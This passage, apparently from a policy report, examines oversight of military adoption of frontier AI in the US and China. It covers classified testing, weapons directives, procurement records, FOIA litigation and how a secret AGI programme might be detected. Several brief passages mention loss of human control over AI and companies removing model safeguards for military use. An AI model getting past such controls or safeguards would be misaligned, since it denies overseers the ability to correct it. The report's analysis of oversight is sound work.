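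The NSA's director has much less protection. Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from the post in April 2025, after about 14 months. The public would also suffer much of the harm if the NSA missed a danger in a commercial model. Naval Reactors shows that a military can oversee its own dangerous technology well, but the conditions that helped it do so are mostly missing in the NSA's case.

### What secrecy is good for

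A strong technical argument for involving security agencies in testing is that they can keep the tests classified. Developers train models on much of the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data, and the next model may then score well because it has seen the answers. A classified test is much less likely to leak this way. The NSA could also base its questions on flaws that foreign hackers are using, which it could not publish without helping other hackers.

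This argument justifies keeping the test questions secret, but not the results. The government could announce that a model had crossed a threshold for hacking ability, give a rough score and explain what the company had done about it, without revealing any questions. It might have to withhold some results, such as a finding that a model could exploit a flaw in a weapon system that the military had not yet fixed. A rule requiring the government to publish results unless it can give a reason not to would allow for such cases.

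Semafor's *View* defends the White House's secrecy on the grounds that safety testing is still immature, so the government has little worth hiding. It also argues that the programme mainly helps by giving the government early knowledge of what is coming, including for offensive cyber operations. Officials may see it that way, but a programme meant mainly to warn the government, and perhaps arm it, is a weak substitute for one that tells the public whether a product is safe.

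The armed forces and intelligence agencies can also help companies protect their models from theft. Under the June memorandum, the NSA's AI Security Center, the Pentagon and other departments are to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. Of all the benefits, this is the easiest to obtain without giving the military power over a company's products. However, the Congressional Research Service warned that government systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers, and even the NSA's secrets can be stolen, as EternalBlue was.

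The third claimed benefit is the power to compel compliance, since a company that ignores a small Commerce Department office might listen to the NSA. But civilian agencies can have this power too. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to report their largest training runs to the Commerce Department, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian agency, can shut down a reactor. An overseer needs legal authority from Congress, and the June order gives the NSA none.

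Secrecy also stops outsiders from correcting the NSA's tests, whereas a university researcher could correct a poor method if CAISI published it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He said this was overshadowing AI's risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

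A sensible division of work would give the NSA the tests that depend on classified knowledge and leave the rest to a civilian office that publishes its results. CAISI's May agreements allowed for classified testing, which shows that a civilian office can also work with secrets. The White House already has most of this system in place, but it has put the security officials in charge and told the civilians to be quiet.

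### Who checks the military

The testing under the June order covers a company's model but not how the armed forces later use it. A model could pass every test and still recommend the wrong building as a target. Other rules are supposed to catch such problems.

The best known is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing but does not ban any weapon. Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces use it, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

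The directive does not cover most of what the armed forces now do with frontier models. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. When a language model ranks targets and an officer approves each strike, the senior review does not apply, even if the officer spends only ten seconds on each. The 2023 text also excludes cyber capabilities, so it does not cover an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network, although hacking is one of the things frontier models do best.

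The administration is also planning changes. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the June memorandum's call for "updated guidance for autonomous weapons systems to match improving capabilities" and noted that Vance had spoken publicly about the need for safeguards on such weapons. New guidance could extend the reviews to targeting software, or make it easier to approve weapons that no human supervises. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees within 30 days of a change.

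Testing rules also depend on having enough staff to carry them out. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The office approves test plans for major weapons and reports to Congress on whether they work in realistic conditions. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing systems that use AI. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 members of the military and one senior leader) and ended its use of contractors. He said this would remove duplication and save more than $300 million a year.

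The armed services still test their own AI, but the cut removes about half of the people whose job was to question the services' results, at a time when Hegseth wants to adopt new models faster. The cut also saves little compared with the cost of a weapon that fails in its first war.

In letters dated 25 March and released by Senator Warner's office, six Democratic senators asked OpenAI, xAI, Amazon Web Services and other suppliers nine questions each. They asked whether anyone had trained or tested the companies' models for autonomous killing or bulk surveillance of Americans, and what the results were. They also asked whether an engineer with a security clearance who saw misuse could report it to company leaders who lacked clearance, and whether any contract stopped the company from telling Congress about unlawful use.

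The senators gave the companies nine days to answer these questions, but the letters had no legal force, and the six senators belonged to the minority party, which cannot normally issue a subpoena on its own. The companies also often cannot see how the military uses their models. The documents that might answer some of the questions are secret, such as the section on system oversight in OpenAI's contract papers, which is entirely redacted.

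Congress has had more success by writing requirements into the annual defence law. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than today's systems, including AGI, and for reducing its risks. It must also study how such AI might develop, what rivals are doing with it and how people could keep control of it.

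The law required the Pentagon to create the committee by 1 April 2026, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met this deadline. The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, within days of the Super Intelligence Force's report, and the committee expires at the end of 2027. Its members are Pentagon officials, so its work is more planning than independent oversight. The committee still matters because Hegseth's AI strategy does not publicly mention AGI, and the report would require senior officers to say in writing what they would do if a system became hard to control.

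The same law orders a team under CDAO to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. CDAO has the technical staff for this, but it also has an interest in finding that the models it chose work well.

### Oversight in China

China regulates civilian AI more tightly than the United States does, since it requires security assessments for many public chatbots, while the NSA relies on American companies to volunteer. A revised Chinese cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 commits the state to monitoring and assessing AI risks. A nonbinding safety framework that Chinese standards officials updated in September 2025 lists loss of human control among the dangers.

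China's civilian regulator has no authority over the Central Military Commission, which sets the PLA's rules. If a PLA unit downloaded Qwen and adapted it to find targets, a civilian assessment of Qwen would not show whether the adapted model could distinguish a tank from a bus.

PLA regulations that took effect in February 2022 require equipment to undergo performance tests, trials in combat-like conditions and further assessment after troops start using it. How the PLA applies these rules to a general-purpose AI model is not public, and some of the models it wants for office work and medical records may not count as equipment.

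In China, too, the same body buys weapons and oversees their testing. The Central Military Commission's Equipment Development Department plans new weapons, manages their testing and buys them. Li Shangfu ran it from 2017 to 2022 and then became defence minister. In June 2024 the Communist Party expelled him for taking and paying bribes and accused him of corrupting the military equipment sector. The case shows that the Party sometimes punishes corruption, but also that corruption can reach the head of the department responsible for testing. Nobody has shown that bribery affected a test of military AI.

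PLA authors seldom discuss uncontrolled AI in public, so they may not expect testers to look for it, though officers may be raising the concern in classified papers. To find out how thoroughly the PLA had tested a model before using it to choose targets, another government would have to rely on its spies or trust what the PLA said.

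## Is the collaboration underreported?

The claim that collaboration between armed forces and AI developers is underreported implies that the collaboration exists, that the press ignores it, and that the public cannot find out what it involves. In the United States, it exists and reporters write about it constantly, but the public knows little about what the contracts require. In China, there is good evidence that the PLA uses commercial models, but very little about whether the developers help it. Foreign reporters often cover the Chinese side, using records that are getting harder to access.

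### What anyone can look up

The Pentagon announced its prototype deals with the four AI companies in July 2025, and Albon wrote about them the next day. Federal procurement records give the dates of the agreements and the money committed so far. The companies publish their usage policies and occasionally parts of a contract. Senators release their letters questioning Hegseth and his suppliers, but rarely have answers to release.

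Court filings are the most informative of these records. Because Anthropic sued, the public can read about the Pentagon's internal memos and learn who can change Claude once it is on a military network. No comparable record exists for Google or xAI, because a company on good terms with the Pentagon has no reason to file its correspondence in court. The public therefore knows most about Anthropic, the one company the Pentagon has expelled, and its case may not be typical of the others.

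Chinese developers do not announce deals with the PLA, so the evidence comes from the PLA's purchasing notices and from papers and patents by military researchers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range that worked with DeepSeek and was capable of "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Two House committees later quoted the same phrases from a notice they dated July 2026. The PLA asked for much the same system twice, unless one of the dates is wrong.

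The main public evidence that a developer's own staff help the PLA is still the committees' uncorroborated claim about visits to Zhipu.

### What the press covers

Coverage of the Anthropic dispute is strong evidence that journalists pay attention to the subject. Fortune's *Pentagon* page lists three stories about the dispute from 25 to 27 February 2026 alone. When the Pentagon announced its deals for classified networks that May, the German broadcaster DW explained them to an international audience, and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post reported them in *US Pentagon signs AI deals with Google, Nvidia and SpaceX*.

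However, there was less reporting than the number of outlets suggests. The Hong Kong article came from an American news agency, and both that article and DW's took much of their information about the deals from the Pentagon's statement.

Some reporters found details that the announcements had left out. Eight days before Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) revealed that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. Almost seven months later, *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) relayed The Intercept's discovery of the disputed refusal clause. By then, anyone following the subject closely already knew that the Pentagon was getting models with fewer restrictions, although there is still no public list of the safeguards the companies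 removed.

The press is more likely to neglect routine paperwork than a public fight between a defence secretary and a chief executive. In the title of an article on OpenAI's small agreement with Cyber Command, Poulson wrote that the contract "went unnoticed", although it appears in the federal procurement record. But such paperwork may contain better evidence of how the military influences a model, for example a clause about test data.

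Western news organisations also cover the Chinese side. The Wall Street Journal wrote about the award notices that CSET had collected, The Decoder covered the later study of PLA requests, and Reuters and CNN ran their own investigations. The greater danger may be exaggeration. In The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), Tessa Baker of CSET warned that losing access to Chinese data could lead foreigners to overestimate China's abilities, based on "hearsay and anecdotes".

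The complaint that the press underreports the collaboration is fair in China's case. PLA Daily publishes officers' theories about AI in war, but no Chinese newspaper is free to investigate who visited Zhipu and why.

### Fourteen months and a lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request US government records, but agencies may withhold classified material and companies' trade secrets. The Intercept had to sue to get the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, about 14 months after the Pentagon announced the agreements, The Intercept published what it had obtained. By then the Pentagon had amended the agreements, broken with Anthropic and used Anthropic's model in a war.

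The documents released in the suit show roughly how much the announcements left out. In July 2025 the public learned the companies' names, the $200 million ceilings and a sentence or two about the purpose. The documents added the exchange of briefings and test data, the companies' risk forecasts and the placement of OpenAI engineers with military units. The government evidently decided that it could release all this safely, so it could probably have released most of it much earlier, and some of the secrecy seems to have been habit.

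The government cites both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality as reasons for its redactions. Corporate confidentiality protects a company from competitors who might want to know what it charges or how it adapts a model for a customer. Both are therefore obstacles to finding out whether OpenAI trains a separate model for the Pentagon.

Even the released pages can mislead, as The Intercept found with the disputed refusal clause, and so can the missing ones. None of the released Google or xAI documents has an oversight section like the blacked-out one in OpenAI's agreement for classified networks. But the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's own agreements for classified networks, where such a section would be, so its absence doesn't show whether the two companies accepted weaker terms.

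### Tradewinds and the $500 million threshold

A reporter has to know a deal exists before asking for the contract. Learning of one can be harder when the Pentagon buys through Tradewinds, a purchasing program run by its AI office, CDAO. A company submits a pitch video of up to five minutes, and evaluators review submissions at least once a month, according to Infobae. Accepted products join an online marketplace with "post-competitive" status, which means any Pentagon office can buy them without holding a new competition.

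In its review of fiscal 2024, Tradewinds counted 967 submissions, of which evaluators had accepted 395. It reported $200 million in awards and an average of 51 days to reach a contract, though a Pentagon official told Wired that some contracts had taken less than a week. Infobae cited a much higher total from the newsletter AI Weekly, $3.26 billion by February 2026. Sales may have grown very quickly, or the higher figure may include several years and other kinds of purchase.

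Tradewinds (2025) published its call for products for September 2025 to May 2026, so the public can read what the Pentagon wants. Only people with a .gov or .mil email address can watch the companies' video pitches. Companies often keep sales pitches private, and a pitch may contain trade secrets. But the scheme now seeks AI agents that help select targets, and outside engineers cannot check companies' claims about what these agents can do.

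OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all take part in Tradewinds, but none has confirmed that it won its current Pentagon agreement through the scheme. Tradewinds is therefore stronger evidence of how the Pentagon can buy AI out of public view than of how these three companies won their agreements.

Infobae's article on the Wired investigation also said that a single other transaction agreement can reach $500 million before the Pentagon has to notify Congress. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* confirms this for prototypes, as does PolicyRisk's copy of the law, updated in September 2026, but the rule for production is stricter.

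| Type of deal and expected cost, with all options | Who must approve it in writing | Notice to the defence committees |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting office, or the agency's director in a few cases | None required |
| Prototype, over $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive, or its director in a few cases | At least 30 days before |
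| Follow-on production, over $100 million | A senior official, such as the under secretary for research and engineering | At the time of the award |

Each 2025 agreement had a $200 million ceiling, so the Pentagon needed an internal finding but did not have to notify Congress. The four together could cost $800 million, but the law applies the notification threshold to each deal separately. Nothing suggests that the Pentagon divided the work to avoid giving notice, since it announced the deals publicly and had good reasons to want several suppliers. If it now moves one of these prototypes into production for more than $100 million, it must notify congressional committees. Emil Michael is one of the officials who can approve that step.

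The public might not learn anything from a notice, because the committees do not have to publish it. The committees might not learn much from it either. Senator Warren knew about the May 2026 deals but not their terms.

An audit would reveal more, because a congressional auditor, unlike a reporter, could ask to see what a company delivered. Under the U.S. Code, a prototype agreement worth more than $5 million must normally let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit agency, examine the company's records. A company is exempt if it had no other agreement in the previous year that gave the government audit access, which might help a newcomer to government work. The Pentagon can also waive the requirement if it first explains its reasons to Congress, and the right to examine records ends three years after the last payment.

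Outsiders have had more success counting the money. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion for nine AI firms in the previous fiscal year. That total covers all their defence work, and some of the nine were included only because they own a large stake in a company with a CDAO award, so it is consistent with the small sums recorded under the 2025 prototype agreements. An expert told the Bulletin that other transaction agreements are a perfect way to arrange "sweetheart deals". That is a fair warning about weak rules, but it does not show that any of these deals was improper.

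### Chinese records that foreigners cannot open

Foreign researchers have been losing access to Chinese sources for several years. The China National Knowledge Infrastructure is a database estimated to hold more than 90% of the country's scholarly publications. In April 2023 it cut foreign universities off from some of its material, apparently on the orders of the security services, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023). Studies of PLA researchers' work with AI depend on papers like those in the database. MERICS's *The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China* found that the authorities also make commercial data providers restrict what foreigners can see.

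More than half of China's official government websites do not open from abroad, but this is not always deliberate. Only about a tenth of the sites clearly block foreign visitors, and most of the other failures seem to come from slow connections and badly organised networks.

The PLA also protects its purchasing information directly. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets* reports that the PLA cut ties with a tendering agency that had sent information by email and WeChat and kept confidential documents on unprotected computers. The agency had been buying for the Strategic Support Force. People from that force's successor, the Cyberspace Force, are said to have visited Zhipu. Purchases by the part of the PLA most likely to want a hacking model may therefore be the hardest for outsiders to see.

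The PLA has continued to publish notices despite these restrictions. CSET found 1,249 AI-related awards from May to December 2024, about a fifth more than in the same months of 2023. However, its collection has no classified documents and is missing a set of contracts from early 2023. CSET does not claim the sample is representative.

The awards in the sample are small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, which might pay for a few servers but would cover little of the cost of training a frontier model. CSET points out that a supplier that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for work the PLA never advertises, so a researcher could see a company's first small sale to the PLA and miss later ones.

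The absence of secret contracts from the public notices probably affects CSET's finding that nearly three-quarters of the suppliers it examined were private firms. The notices overstate private firms' share if the PLA gives more of its secret work to the state-owned defence groups, and understate it if the PLA prefers private firms for secret AI work. Outsiders cannot tell which is true because they cannot see the secret contracts.

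A redacted American contract still has headings and page numbers, so a reporter can see where text is missing and ask a judge to order its release. But a foreign researcher who finds nothing in a Chinese database usually does not know whether the authorities removed a record or none ever existed.

### What a secret programme would leave behind

The Pentagon redacts even ordinary contracts and the PLA hides even routine purchases, so these gaps are weak evidence that either is secretly building AGI with an AI company, although some people take them as a sign of it. Failing to find such a programme is also weak evidence that none exists, because it would be unlikely to appear in public contracts and notices.

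Finding no evidence of a secret programme counts more against its existence if the search was likely to detect one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that such a programme exists. Finding nothing lowers that estimate to about 4% if the search would detect an existing programme 20% of the time, and to about 0.5% if it would detect one 90% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why it is worth looking for traces that a large programme would struggle to hide.

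The most visible sign of an unreported programme would be its computing power. A building with enough chips to train a frontier model needs a large power supply and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A big new data centre with no known commercial owner would be suspicious. In China, so would a very large purchase of scarce chips by a company that released no new product afterwards. A programme could avoid this suspicion by using a company's existing data centre, since satellite images don't show what the computers inside are doing. The clue would then be that the company had far more chips than its customers and published models could account for, but outsiders can estimate this only roughly.

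A programme would also need experienced researchers, who are few enough that their colleagues tend to know where they work. Other researchers would notice if several left at about the same time and nobody knew where they had gone. In the United States, a company might also start asking for security clearances in advertisements for pre-training jobs. Asking for a clearance for an engineer who installs finished models on a classified network would be much weaker evidence of a programme, because companies already need cleared engineers for that work.

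Money is easier to hide. The US government publishes its total annual intelligence spending, roughly $100 billion, but few of the details. That total could hide a programme costing $1 billion a year, but not one costing $50 billion. China publishes a defence total that most foreign analysts consider too low, which leaves more room for hidden spending. In either country, a company could pay for the work out of its own revenue, and the spending would not appear in a government budget.

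A sudden stop in publication has revealed a secret programme before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. The same clue would be less useful in the United States today, because OpenAI and its American competitors already keep most of their training methods secret for commercial reasons. It would be more useful in China, where DeepSeek has described its methods in detail. If DeepSeek stopped publishing but kept hiring researchers and buying chips, that would be worth investigating, though the company might only have decided to start charging for its best models.
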